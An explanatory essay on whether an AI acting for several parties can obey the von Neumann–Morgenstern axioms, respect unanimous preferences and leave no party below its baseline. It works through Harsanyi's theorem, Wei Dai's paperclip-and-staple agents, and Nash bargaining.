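# Can an AI that is fair to several parties leave none of them worse off and still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms?

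## What is being asked of the AI?

Decision theory is about how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. Social choice theory is about how to turn the conflicting preferences of several people into one decision. Both apply to an AI that acts for several parties, because it chooses as a single agent, nearly always under uncertainty, for people (or companies, governments, or other AIs) who want different things.

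The AI is asked to meet three demands. Its preferences should be coherent, in a sense that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made exact in the 1940s. It should prefer one option to another whenever all the parties do. And it should leave nobody worse off, in expectation, than they would have been without it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, argued in 2008 and again in 2013 that an AI cannot always meet all three. When the demands are worded loosely, they are easy to confuse and the conflict is hard to see, so precise definitions matter here.

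### Preferences over lotteries

An AI rarely gets to pick an outcome. It picks an action, and the action makes some outcomes likelier than others. Decision theorists use the word lottery for any set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each; a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. Write $p \succsim q$ for "the agent finds lottery $p$ at least as good as lottery $q$", $p \succ q$ for a strict preference, and $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ for the mixture that yields $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on these preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set them out in words, and Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, gives them in symbols:

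- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all $p$ and $q$, either $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$, or both, in which case the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. If $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it still settles every comparison. If $p \succ q \succ r$, there are probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ q \succ \beta p + (1-\beta) r$.
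- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, does not change which one the agent prefers. For every $r$ and every $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1, $p \succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$.

Suppose an agent chooses between $p$ and $q$, but will get $r$ instead if a coin lands tails. The case for independence is roughly that the choice matters only on heads, and the agent already knows which of the two it prefers. Critics still attack this axiom more than the other three.

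Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome $x$, makes the following true for all lotteries:

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

Each sum is an expected utility, found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An agent with preferences of this kind is VNM-rational. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices match those of something that maximises the expected value of $u$. The agent need not calculate anything or represent utilities as numbers internally.

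The agent's utilities are derived from its own choices between gambles. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, someone likes bananas best, then strawberries, then coconuts. We give a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. We then offer her either a strawberry or a gamble that yields a banana with probability $s$ and a coconut otherwise, and vary $s$ until she does not care which she gets. If that happens at 70%, a strawberry has utility 0.7. The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, so any function $au + b$ with $a$ positive represents her preferences as well as the utility function $u$ does, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

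VNM utilities represent a person's preferences among lotteries, not amounts of happiness. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* illustrates this with a small money gamble. If someone prefers $500 for sure to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, her VNM utility rises more from nothing to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. This difference only restates her preference for the sure $500 and doesn't measure how much each sum pleases her. If her utilities for $0, $500 and $1,000 are 1, 2.2 and 3, cubing the expected utility of every lottery keeps all lotteries in the same order but makes the step from $500 to $1,000 the bigger one. The original numbers are special because they fit the expected-utility formula, in which a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.

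Ethicists dispute whether VNM utility measures well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that "well-being" did not refer to any one precise quantity before decision theory, so it was legitimate to use the VNM scale to make the word precise. The question about the AI doesn't depend on this dispute, because a party's utility function here represents only which lotteries that party would choose over which others. The online essay *VNM expected utility theory* has a relevant heading, "Sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare." Giving weight to a party's VNM utility gives its preferences influence over the AI's decisions, but may not make the party any happier.

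### What the AI can reach, and what the parties had before

Let $U_i(p)$ be the expected utility of lottery $p$ to party $i$, where the parties are numbered 1 to $n$. Each lottery the AI could bring about then gives a list of $n$ numbers, which for two parties is a point on a graph. The feasible set is the collection of all such points. Because the AI can also toss a fair or weighted coin to choose between any two things it could do, every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. The set is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. This assumes that the parties and the AI agree on the probabilities. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible points at which no party can gain unless another loses.

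The baseline is the list $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of expected utilities that the parties would get if nobody built the AI. Each is usually an average over uncertain outcomes in which the parties might fight, bargain or do neither. The no-harm constraint requires the AI to choose a lottery $p$ with $U_i(p) \ge d_i$ for every party $i$. The constraint is ex ante, meaning it applies before the uncertainty is resolved, so a party may still be unlucky afterwards. It compares utilities only on each party's own scale, so the choice of endpoints for those scales doesn't affect it.

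The Pareto principle, that if every party prefers one option to another then so does the AI, can sound like the same idea. A case with two parties pulls them apart. The AI can bring about X or Y, or any lottery between them, and the expected utilities are these:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An AI that maximises the plain sum of the parties' expected utilities satisfies the Pareto principle, since anything that raises both utilities raises the sum. It also picks X, which lowers party 2's utility from 3 to 1. The Pareto principle does not rule this out, because it applies only where the parties agree, and party 1 prefers X to the baseline while party 2 prefers the baseline. Conversely, an AI that kept to the baseline when Y was available would harm nobody but would ignore the parties' unanimous preference for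 Y.

This example is easy to fix. If the AI counts party 2's utility double, X scores 12 and Y scores 14, so the AI picks Y and both parties end up above 3. The central question is whether some choice of weights can always fix the problem. But first, why should a rational AI weigh and add utilities at all?

### Harsanyi's theorem

The reason is a result from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, had no machine in mind. He was asking how a person should judge what is good for society, given the preferences of its members. In Mongin and Pivato's statement of the theorem, each individual has VNM preferences over the same lotteries, and so does the observer who judges on behalf of all. The link between them is Pareto indifference: where every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.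 Then the observer's expected utility $W$ has the form

$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b$$

for some constants $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b$. Put an AI in the observer's place and the result is a weighted-sum AI, one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

The conclusion looks far stronger than what went into it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a proof for two people that makes it less mysterious. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Consider two ways of using a fair coin. In the shared toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in either toss, so she is indifferent between them, and Bob is indifferent for the same reason.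 By the Pareto condition the observer must be indifferent too. Now set the observer's utility at 0 when both get coconuts and write out the expected utilities of the two tosses:

$$\tfrac12 W(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 W(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is the value of giving Ann the apple plus the value of giving Bob the strawberry. The weights come from cases where only one person's fruit varies. If Ann's own utility for an apple is 0.6, she is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise). When Bob gets a coconut either way, the observer must be indifferent too, so the observer values Ann's getting an apple at 0.6 times the value of her getting a banana. The value the observer assigns to Ann's getting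 a banana is Ann's weight, and Bob's weight is found in the same way.

The fruit version requires that we can give Ann something without changing what Bob gets, which is often impossible when parties are in conflict. A more general argument doesn't need this assumption. By Pareto indifference, any two lotteries that correspond to the same point of the feasible set must have the same $W$, so $W$ depends only on the point. Because $W$ is an expected utility, the $W$ of a coin toss between two points is the average of their $W$s, weighted by the coin's probabilities. A function on a convex set that averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, which is the formula above.

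The VNM axioms rule out any curvature in $W$, and the Pareto condition makes $W$ depend only on the parties' expected utilities. An egalitarian might object that the observer must then be indifferent between the two tosses, even though the split toss is certain to leave one person with a coconut while the other does well, and both fare alike however the shared toss lands.

### The same theorem for a "Friendly AI"

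In 2013 AlexMennen, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, applied the theorem to AI in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what the forum called a "Friendly AI", one that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more the people they wished to be, so far as those wishes agree. Harsanyi had allowed something similar in a note to the 1955 paper, which let readers replace people's actual preferences with "true" ones, those they would show with perfect information and perfect logic.

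AlexMennen assumed that every person and the AI are VNM-rational, that the AI prefers A to B if every person does, and that there is at least one pair of options from which everyone strictly prefers the same one. It follows that the AI maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of the people's utility functions.

His unanimity axiom concerns strict preferences and Harsanyi's concerns indifference, but he derived Harsanyi's condition from his own with a short argument. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Mix a tiny chance of C into A, and an equally tiny chance of D into B. Everyone now prefers the first mixture to the second, so the AI must as well. This holds however tiny the chance, so by continuity the AI cannot strictly prefer B to A. Mixing C into B and D into A shows that the AI cannot strictly prefer A to B either, so it must be indifferent,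 as Harsanyi required. The same reasoning shows that an AI's own preference can do harm even if it concerns only matters nobody else cares about. If that preference has any weight in the AI's utility function, it will outweigh some small gain that everyone would have shared.

The third assumption ensures that the Pareto principle constrains the AI. If two parties have exactly opposed interests, they never both prefer one outcome to another, so any AI satisfies the principle. AlexMennen thought such exact opposition would almost never occur, since even bitter enemies care a little about something other than thwarting each other.

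AlexMennen was arguing against people who wanted to add something to the sum, especially a term for equality. An AI might, for example, score each outcome by adding the two parties' utilities and subtracting the gap between them. It can choose an outcome that gives both parties 4, or a fair coin toss that gives one party 10 and the other 0. The sure outcome scores 8. The coin toss scores 0 however it lands, because the gap of 10 cancels the total of 10. The AI therefore takes the sure outcome, even though both parties prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected 5. AlexMennen concluded that a designer who insists on such a term risks building an AI that acts against everyone's preferences, and can rule this out only by having it maximise a weighted sum. On his account, equality matters because people dislike risk, and their utility functions already reflect that dislike.

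The mathematics holds, but the lesson is more open than he made it. Someone who values equality between people for its own sake can respond to the same example by giving up the Pareto principle for lotteries, and Greaves counts this as a principled reason to reject it. A commenter under the post made the general point that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should say which premise they reject. The same commenter noticed an unstated premise, a fixed population with fixed preferences, and AlexMennen added it to the post. Another asked why the mere possibility of a bad choice should be decisive, without any estimate of how likely or how harmful it was. The reply was that one could always patch an AI that violated unanimity with the rule "if one option is best in expectation for everybody, take it". Hardly anyone could deny that this improves the AI, yet the patched AI would no longer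 be VNM-rational. That is a good argument for unanimity, but it also implies that an AI that breaks the VNM axioms can be better than one that satisfies them. People who would rather give up an axiom than the no-harm constraint can use this point in their favor.

### What the theorem leaves open

Pareto indifference alone leaves open a great deal about the weights, including their signs. An AI that maximised party 1's utility minus party 2's would satisfy it, and Harsanyi said in a note that he needed a further postulate to exclude negative weights. AlexMennen's unanimity axiom excludes them if the parties' utilities can vary independently. If party 2 had a negative weight, the AI would reject a change that gave everyone else a small gain and party 2 a very large one, although all of them wanted it. A weight of zero is still possible, because an AI that obeys party 1 and ignores everyone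 else never goes against a unanimous preference. Zuber makes the corresponding remark about dictatorship under the weak form of the Pareto principle. Guaranteeing every party a positive weight requires a stronger condition, under which the AI prefers any change that benefits at least one party and makes none worse off.

The axioms also leave the sizes of the weights open, so a ratio of a million to one satisfies every axiom. Mongin and Pivato point out that the weights may not be unique even when everybody's utility function is held fixed, because if two parties want exactly the same things, only the total of their two weights matters. Zuber rules this out by assuming that for each party there is some pair of options on which that party has a preference and all the others are indifferent. Even then, the weights are unique only for a given AI, and another AI with different weights would satisfy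 the axioms equally well. Harsanyi at first accepted that each observer would have his own weighting, and Mongin and Pivato regret that he later gave up the idea.

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the utility it multiplies. VNM utility permits doubling all of party 2's numbers in the table above. X then gives 10 and 2, Y gives 4 and 10, and party 2's baseline is 6. Nobody's preferences have changed, and X still leaves party 2 below its baseline, but the plain sum now favours Y instead of X, as it did when party 2 counted double. The designer therefore has to choose a common scale before the AI can weigh everyone equally, for example by setting each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Neither the VNM axioms nor the Pareto principle gives a reason to prefer that scale to another. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the scales so that the weights come out equal, but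 Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this step.

Even with this much freedom, a designer may not always be able to find weights that keep every party at or above its baseline, as doubling party 2's weight did in the example. None of Harsanyi's or AlexMennen's axioms involves a baseline. In the comments under AlexMennen's post, Wei Dai proposed adding a requirement that no party fall below its baseline, and immediately said that it conflicts with the other axioms. His example had one agent who wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another who wants to turn it into staples.

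## How do two agents with all-or-nothing goals produce the conflict?

Dai first used paperclips and staples five years before that comment, to refute one of his own proposals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a July post to the SL4 mailing list, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. The companies can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which avoids this but leaves the owners depending on managers with interests of their own. Two AIs could merge more easily by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, checking once that it would do so, and giving it all their information and assets. Dai speculated that any society of AIs might keep merging in this way until only one was left.

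By September, Dai had found a case in which the plan fails. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples. Each gets 1 util (one unit of utility) if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. These utility functions are all-or-nothing because partial success is worth no more than failure. Each AI's expected utility is therefore its probability of success.

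The two AIs can't both succeed, but they could both fail, either by fighting a war that devastates them both or by converting half the universe each, which leaves both short of 60%. So they have something to gain from an agreement.

Suppose they build the third AI as Dai had proposed in July, and it counts each goal as worth 1 util. It works out which of the two goals it is more likely to achieve and pursues that one alone, however small the difference. If the parties know these probabilities beforehand, the AI with the less likely goal knows that it will get nothing, and it refuses to merge. Both would accept a merged AI that gave each goal about an even chance, but an AI that preferred such a gamble to either goal would not be maximising expected utility. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be unable to agree on a rational successor and yet able to agree on an "irrational" one. He suspected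 that standard decision theory suits individuals and does not suit an AI that represents a group. (In a second example in the same post, different beliefs cause similar trouble.)

Dai wrote that the disadvantaged AI should hold out for a probability close to 50%, but his argument doesn't depend on a probability that high. Merging benefits an AI whenever it raises the AI's chance of success, so an AI with a 10% chance of winning a war should accept a merger that gives it an 11% chance of success. The 2008 post gives no odds for the war, so we can't tell from it how much each side could insist on.

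### The 2013 numbers

Dai supplied the odds in his comment under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. There the threshold is 90% instead of 60%, and a designer wants an AI that meets the no-harm constraint, whereas the earlier question was whether to merge. Without the AI, the two agents would probably fight for control of the universe. Dai gave each a 30% chance of success, which leaves a 40% chance that neither gets what it wants. The baseline is therefore (0.3, 0.3), with the paperclip agent's utility first.

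Assume for now that the AI can fill the universe with either item. If it makes paperclips with probability $p$ and staples otherwise, the agents' expected utilities are $(p, 1-p)$. If it splits the universe between them, they get $(0, 0)$. This is true for any threshold above one half, so changing the threshold from 60% to 90% makes no difference here. The feasible set is a triangle with corners at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the Pareto frontier is the side joining the first two. The baseline lies inside the triangle, well short of that side, so both agents can do better.

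The no-harm constraint requires $p \ge 0.3$ for the paperclip agent and $1-p \ge 0.3$ for the staple agent, so

$$0.3 \le p \le 0.7.$$

A fair coin, with $p = 0.5$, is comfortably inside this range.

Now add the other two demands. Both agents prefer the fair coin to the war, so AlexMennen's version of Harsanyi's theorem applies and the AI must maximise a weighted sum. With weight $a$ on the paperclip agent and $b$ on the staple agent, that sum is

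$$ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)p.$$

When $a$ is larger than $b$, the sum rises with $p$, so the AI sets $p = 1$ and makes only paperclips. The staple agent's expected utility falls from 0.3 to 0. When $b$ is larger, the AI sets $p = 0$ and the paperclip agent gets nothing. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so weights of 51 and 49 lead to the same choice as 99 and 1.

In the earlier example with options X and Y, doubling party 2's weight moved the AI to Y, which was reasonably good for both parties. No outcome is reasonably good for both the paperclip agent and the staple agent. As the staple agent's weight increases, the AI keeps giving everything to the paperclip agent until the staple agent's weight is the larger of the two, and then it gives everything to the staple agent.

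Only equal weights avoid this. The term $(a-b)p$ then disappears and every value of $p$ gets the same score, so the AI is indifferent between tossing a fair coin, tossing a heavily biased one, and making paperclips for certain.

### Why no lottery beats all of its outcomes

The conflict follows from the independence axiom, and deriving it doesn't require the weighted-sum formula, utilities, or the two agents. Let $P$ be paperclips for certain, $S$ staples for certain, and $M$ the lottery $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)S$, where $0 < \alpha < 1$. Suppose an AI strictly prefers $M$ to $P$ and to $S$.

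Getting $P$ for certain is the same as getting $P$ with probability $\alpha$ and $P$ otherwise. The preference for $M$ over $P$ can therefore be written as

$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha)S \succ \alpha P + (1-\alpha)P.$$

The two sides share a chance $\alpha$ of $P$. By independence this common part makes no difference, so the AI must prefer what is left on the one side to what is left on the other, which means $S \succ P$. The preference for $M$ over $S$ can be written out in the same way:

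$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha)S \succ \alpha S + (1-\alpha)S.$$

Here the common part is a chance $1-\alpha$ of $S$, and removing it leaves $P \succ S$. The AI would have to prefer both staples to paperclips and paperclips to staples, which is impossible.

The argument infers preferences between the things mixed from preferences between the mixtures, so it needs the axiom to say "exactly when". Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, treats this two-way form as the most straightforward version of independence. The proof doesn't use completeness or continuity, so an AI that gave up either of them but kept independence still couldn't prefer the lottery to both of its outcomes.

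The result extends to lotteries with more outcomes, though the extension also uses completeness and transitivity. We can replace the other outcomes, one at a time, with the one that the AI likes at least as much as any of them. By independence, no replacement makes the lottery worse. Only the best outcome is left at the end, so it must be at least as good as the original lottery. In terms of utilities, a lottery's value is an average of its outcomes' utilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

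Betweenness, a weaker property than independence, is enough to rule out a preference for the coin. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, defines it as follows. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, any mixture of the two ranks strictly between them, and if it is indifferent, every mixture is just as good as either. Segal (2023), in *∀ or ∃ ?*, points out that independence implies betweenness, because the third lottery in the axiom can be one of the two under comparison, as in the proof above. Betweenness does not imply independence. Dekel keeps betweenness, drops independence, and gets a theory that allows some patterns of choice that expected utility theory rules out. An AI built on this theory could break the VNM axioms and still never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. A designer who wants an AI to prefer the coin toss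 must therefore give up betweenness as well as independence.

### Picking the fair lottery without preferring it

A VNM-rational AI can still toss the coin without violating any axiom, because with equal weights a fair toss is as good as anything else it could do. But it could also make paperclips for certain without violating any axiom, and its preferences give it no reason to favor either option.

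The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this the difference between picking and choosing. In their usage, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, an agent chooses an option only when differences in its preferences determine what it takes. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins from a shelf picks a tin without choosing it. An AI with equal weights can pick the fair lottery in the same sense.

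Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, makes a similar distinction for an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. A VNM-rational arbitrator who is indifferent between them may flip a coin, but only as a "second order principle" that applies after her preferences have determined which options are best. If she thinks flipping the coin is right and giving the item directly to either person is wrong, she strictly prefers the flip to both of its outcomes, which violates the VNM axioms.

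So a designer might give the AI equal weights and add a tie-breaking rule that selects, among equally good options, one that leaves nobody below the baseline. If it could choose any value of $p$, this AI would choose one between 0.3 and 0.7, which would satisfy all three demands in that decision.

It fails as soon as no coin is available. Suppose the AI can only make paperclips, make staples, or leave the two agents to fight. Call the last option $B$, for baseline. The no-harm constraint requires the AI to choose $B$, because either alternative would take one agent from 0.3 to 0. For the AI's preferences to lead to that choice, it must find $B$ at least as good as $P$ and at least as good as $S$. Both agents prefer the fair lottery $M$ to the war, so by the Pareto principle the AI does too. Putting these together gives

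$$M \succ B \succsim P \quad\text{and}\quad M \succ B \succsim S.$$

The AI would then strictly prefer $M$ to both of $M$'s outcomes, which violates independence. The conflict involves all three demands. The no-harm constraint ranks $B$ at least as high as $P$ and $S$, the Pareto principle ranks $M$ above $B$, and the VNM axioms rule out the resulting preference.

With both weights set at 1, paperclips and staples each score 1 and the war scores 0.6, so the AI will take one agent's chance away. The rule for ties doesn't prevent this, because the option that harms no one scores lower than the other two. Changing the weights doesn't help either. The larger weight is always at least half of the total, and the war scores only three-tenths of the total, so every weighted-sum AI ranks one agent's complete victory above the war.

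The VNM axioms apply to preferences over all lotteries, so the preferences of an AI that is rational in this sense should make sense whether or not a coin is available. This holds even if, as a designer could reply, an AI will nearly always have some way to randomise. Peitler turns the point into a bargaining axiom, "no benefit of randomization", which requires that anything the group would select when it cannot randomise still be among its selections when it can. An AI that always obeys the no-harm constraint and the Pareto principle breaks this axiom, because it leaves the agents to fight when it has no coin but no longer does so once it has one.

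### How easily the tie breaks

Even when the AI does have a coin, the rule for ties depends on there being an exact tie, and so far the example has guaranteed one by assuming that the AI is certain to succeed at whatever it tries. Suppose instead that an attempt to make paperclips succeeds with probability 0.99 and an attempt to make staples with probability 0.98. The agents' expected utilities are now $(0.99p,\ 0.98(1-p))$, and with both weights at 1 the AI maximises

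$$0.99p + 0.98(1-p) = 0.98 + 0.01p.$$

The total is largest at $p = 1$, so the AI always makes paperclips. Compared with a fair coin, this raises the total by 0.005, from 0.985 to 0.99, but takes the staple agent from 0.49 to 0. The rule for ties doesn't apply, because only one option is best. Dai had this outcome in mind in 2008 when he wrote that the merged AI would follow the likelier goal even if it was only slightly likelier.

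Different weights can restore the indifference. If the paperclip agent's weight is $a$ and the staple agent's is $b$, the AI is indifferent between the two goals only when $0.99a = 0.98b$, so the ratio of $a$ to $b$ must be 0.98 to 0.99. It is hard to see this ratio as a judgement about how much each agent's interests should count, because the designer has worked it out from the AI's manufacturing prospects purely to produce a tie.

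The ratio also has to stay right as the AI learns. If a new estimate raises the chance of success with staples from 0.98 to 0.981, the tie is gone, and an AI with those weights makes only staples. A small change like this determines which agent the AI ruins, but it hardly affects which lotteries are harmless. With success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the no-harm constraint allows every $p$ from about 0.303 to about 0.694, almost the same range as before.

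The same geometry arises when engineers design systems with several objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) concerns Markov decision processes, which model an agent that acts repeatedly, with each action affecting the probabilities of what happens next. If the designer ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the objectives, a corner of the Pareto frontier is among the best points, whatever the weights. A nonlinear rule may have its best point in the interior of one of the frontier's flat faces, and the agent may have to randomise to reach it. The corners of Dai's frontier are all paperclips and all staples, and every compromise lies between them.

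### The flat part of the frontier

Other commenters objected to the no-harm demand itself, and Dai replied that his wording had distracted from the real problem. His restatement, also under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, doesn't mention a baseline. He suggested that fairness may matter because the parties have to bargain with one another, or because some people value it for its own sake. In either case, the most preferred outcome may lie on a flat part of the Pareto frontier, and preferences that single out such an outcome are not VNM-rational.

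On a graph of the two agents' utilities, all the points that a weighted-sum AI finds equally good lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The AI's favourite point is where this line last touches the feasible set as it slides outwards. If the frontier is straight there, the line last touches it either at a corner or along the whole straight stretch, never at just one point in the middle. If the frontier bulges outwards, the line can touch it at a single point between the ends. In the paperclip example, the frontier is one straight stretch from end to end.

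Bargaining theory supplies well-known rules that do single out a point in the middle. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties should settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. In Dai's example that product is

$$(p - 0.3)(0.7 - p).$$

The product of the two agents' gains is zero at both ends of the no-harm range and largest at $p = 0.5$, so Nash's rule selects only the fair coin. For Peitler's indivisible item, Nash's rule and a rival rule from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky likewise select the coin flip and reject both direct awards. Peitler concludes that neither rule is rational in the VNM sense.

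Dai said that VNM-rationality doesn't seem to be "closed under bargaining". In mathematics, the whole numbers are closed under addition because adding two of them always gives another whole number. The paperclip agent and the staple agent are both VNM-rational, and each has good reason to agree to a fair coin. But no VNM-rational agent could prefer the fair coin to everything else the two might have agreed to.

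## When does the conflict arise, and when does it disappear?

The frontier for Dai's two agents is a straight line, and each endpoint leaves one of them below its baseline. Many other parties can share an AI without the conflict. Whether the conflict arises depends on the shape of the feasible set and where the baseline lies in it.

### A weighted sum for every efficient policy

If a point $x$ is on the Pareto frontier, the AI can't reach any point that every party would prefer to $x$. With two parties, these preferred points fill the region above and to the right of $x$. The feasible set and the preferred region therefore have no point in common, and since both are convex, a straight line can separate them (or a hyperplane, with more than two parties). The line must pass through $x$, because $x$ is feasible and there are points of the preferred region as close to it as we like.

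The line has the equation $au_1 + bu_2 = k$, and the feasible set lies on the side where the sum is at most $k$. Since $x$ is on the line, no feasible point has a larger weighted sum than $x$. Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative. If $a$ were, we could cross the line while staying in the preferred region, by raising party 1's utility until the sum fell below $k$. Mathematicians call this line a supporting line, or supporting hyperplane, because it touches the feasible set without cutting through it.

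Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, used this argument on LessWrong and credited the theorem to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. It concerns policies, which are complete plans for what to do after every possible observation, and a list of values, each of which assigns a number to every policy. The chooser must be able to toss a weighted coin between any two policies, and none of the values may concern the coin itself. Then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

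$$c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 + \dots + c_nv_n$$

for some non-negative constants $c_1, \dots, c_n$. The ratio of two constants is a price at which the chooser should trade one value for another, hence "fungibility". One commenter pointed out that setting every constant to zero satisfies this statement trivially. The proof in *Appendix to: A fungibility theorem* rules that out, because it produces an actual hyperplane and so at least one constant above zero. It covers only a finite list of values, and it doesn't guarantee that a Pareto-optimal policy exists unless the set of attainable scores is closed and bounded.

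Harsanyi assumed that the observer who judges for everyone is VNM-rational. Nisan assumed only that the chooser wants more of each value, and hoped to give people who violate the VNM axioms a reason to start maximising a weighted sum of those values. If their present policy is not Pareto-optimal, some policy that maximises such a sum gives them more of one value and no less of any other. But this is no reason to abandon the fair coin in Dai's example, because the coin is already Pareto-optimal.

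The theorem is also sensitive to which things are listed as separate values. Another commenter imagined someone who needs both food and water and lists them separately. Offered 1,000 units of whichever has the higher weight or 100 units of each, a weighted-sum maximiser takes the 1,000 and dies after a day, when the other option would have lasted about 100 days. The mistake is to treat food and water as independently valuable. A party's VNM utility function avoids this because it covers everything the party cares about, including how one thing affects the value of another.

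### Finding the weights

Weights on the parties' utilities select a policy only if its weighted sum is higher than every other policy's. The fair coin maximises the weighted sum for some weights, but making paperclips for certain ties with it, so those weights don't select the coin.

Even where the weights select one point, somebody has to find them. In the comments under *A fungibility theorem*, Dai compared two ways to build an AI that follows a bargaining rule such as Nash's. A designer could compute the frontier, find Nash's point, read the weights off the frontier's slope there, and build an AI that maximises the weighted sum and so finds the same point again. Or the designer could build an AI that applies Nash's rule directly. Dai saw no reason to prefer the first design, since the designer has already found Nash's point before the weighted-sum AI starts. Nisan agreed that the right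 weights depend on the shape of the frontier and that the theorem doesn't help anyone compute them. A commenter under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* drew a useful comparison with prime numbers. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, but a calculation can output such a number without multiplying primes.

Someone else in the fungibility discussion thought that the weights could be set first, without looking at any frontier. Two people who pool their money for a lottery ticket might weight their preferences by how much each paid in. This method is simple and may even be fair, but it ignores what each would have had without the deal, which can matter a lot. In the same commenter's example, one ticket is worth 0.66 to the first person and 1.24 to the second, and another is worth 0.64 and 1.86. The second ticket has the larger sum. Suppose that buying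 nothing is worth 0.635 to the first person and 1 to the second, and that they must choose one ticket outright. Nash's rule multiplies their gains over buying nothing, which gives $0.025 \times 0.24 = 0.006$ for the first ticket and $0.005 \times 0.86 = 0.0043$ for the second, so it favours the first. An AI that maximises a weighted sum would choose that ticket only if the first person's weight were more than 31 times the second's. If a new ticket came along that the first person badly wanted, that person's bargaining advantage would vanish, and the weights would have to change again.

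Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute once looked for a single right way to resolve negotiations or merge moral theories. According to *Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy*, they thought everyone should maximise a weighted sum, but found problems with every way of setting the weights.

### The corner condition

Any weights that harm nobody satisfy the no-harm constraint, even if they aren't the best weights. Suppose the AI has finitely many courses of action and can randomize among them. The feasible set is then a polygon, or a solid with flat faces if there are more than two parties. Each corner is the result of a course of action the AI can take without randomizing. Positive weights that guarantee no harm exist exactly when some corner on the Pareto frontier gives every party at least its baseline. "Guarantee" means that nobody falls below the baseline, whichever option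 the AI picks among those that are equally good under the weights.

Such a corner is necessary. For any positive weights, at least one corner has the highest weighted sum, because a lottery's weighted sum is an average of the sums of the corners it mixes. This corner is on the frontier, since any change that helped one party and hurt nobody would raise the sum. The AI might pick this corner, so if the weights guarantee no harm, the corner must give everyone at least the baseline.

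Such a corner is also enough to remove the conflict. By the supporting-line argument, it maximises some weighted sum, and when the feasible set has finitely many corners, we can always choose weights that are all positive. If other points tie with it, we can break the tie in its favour by changing the weights slightly, just as a ruler lying against one side of a box can pivot until it touches only the corner. The AI's single best option is then one that leaves no party worse off.

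Y in the earlier table was a corner of this kind. The AI chooses Y whenever party 2's weight is more than 1.5 times party 1's. Dai's frontier has only two corners, and each leaves one of the agents far worse off.

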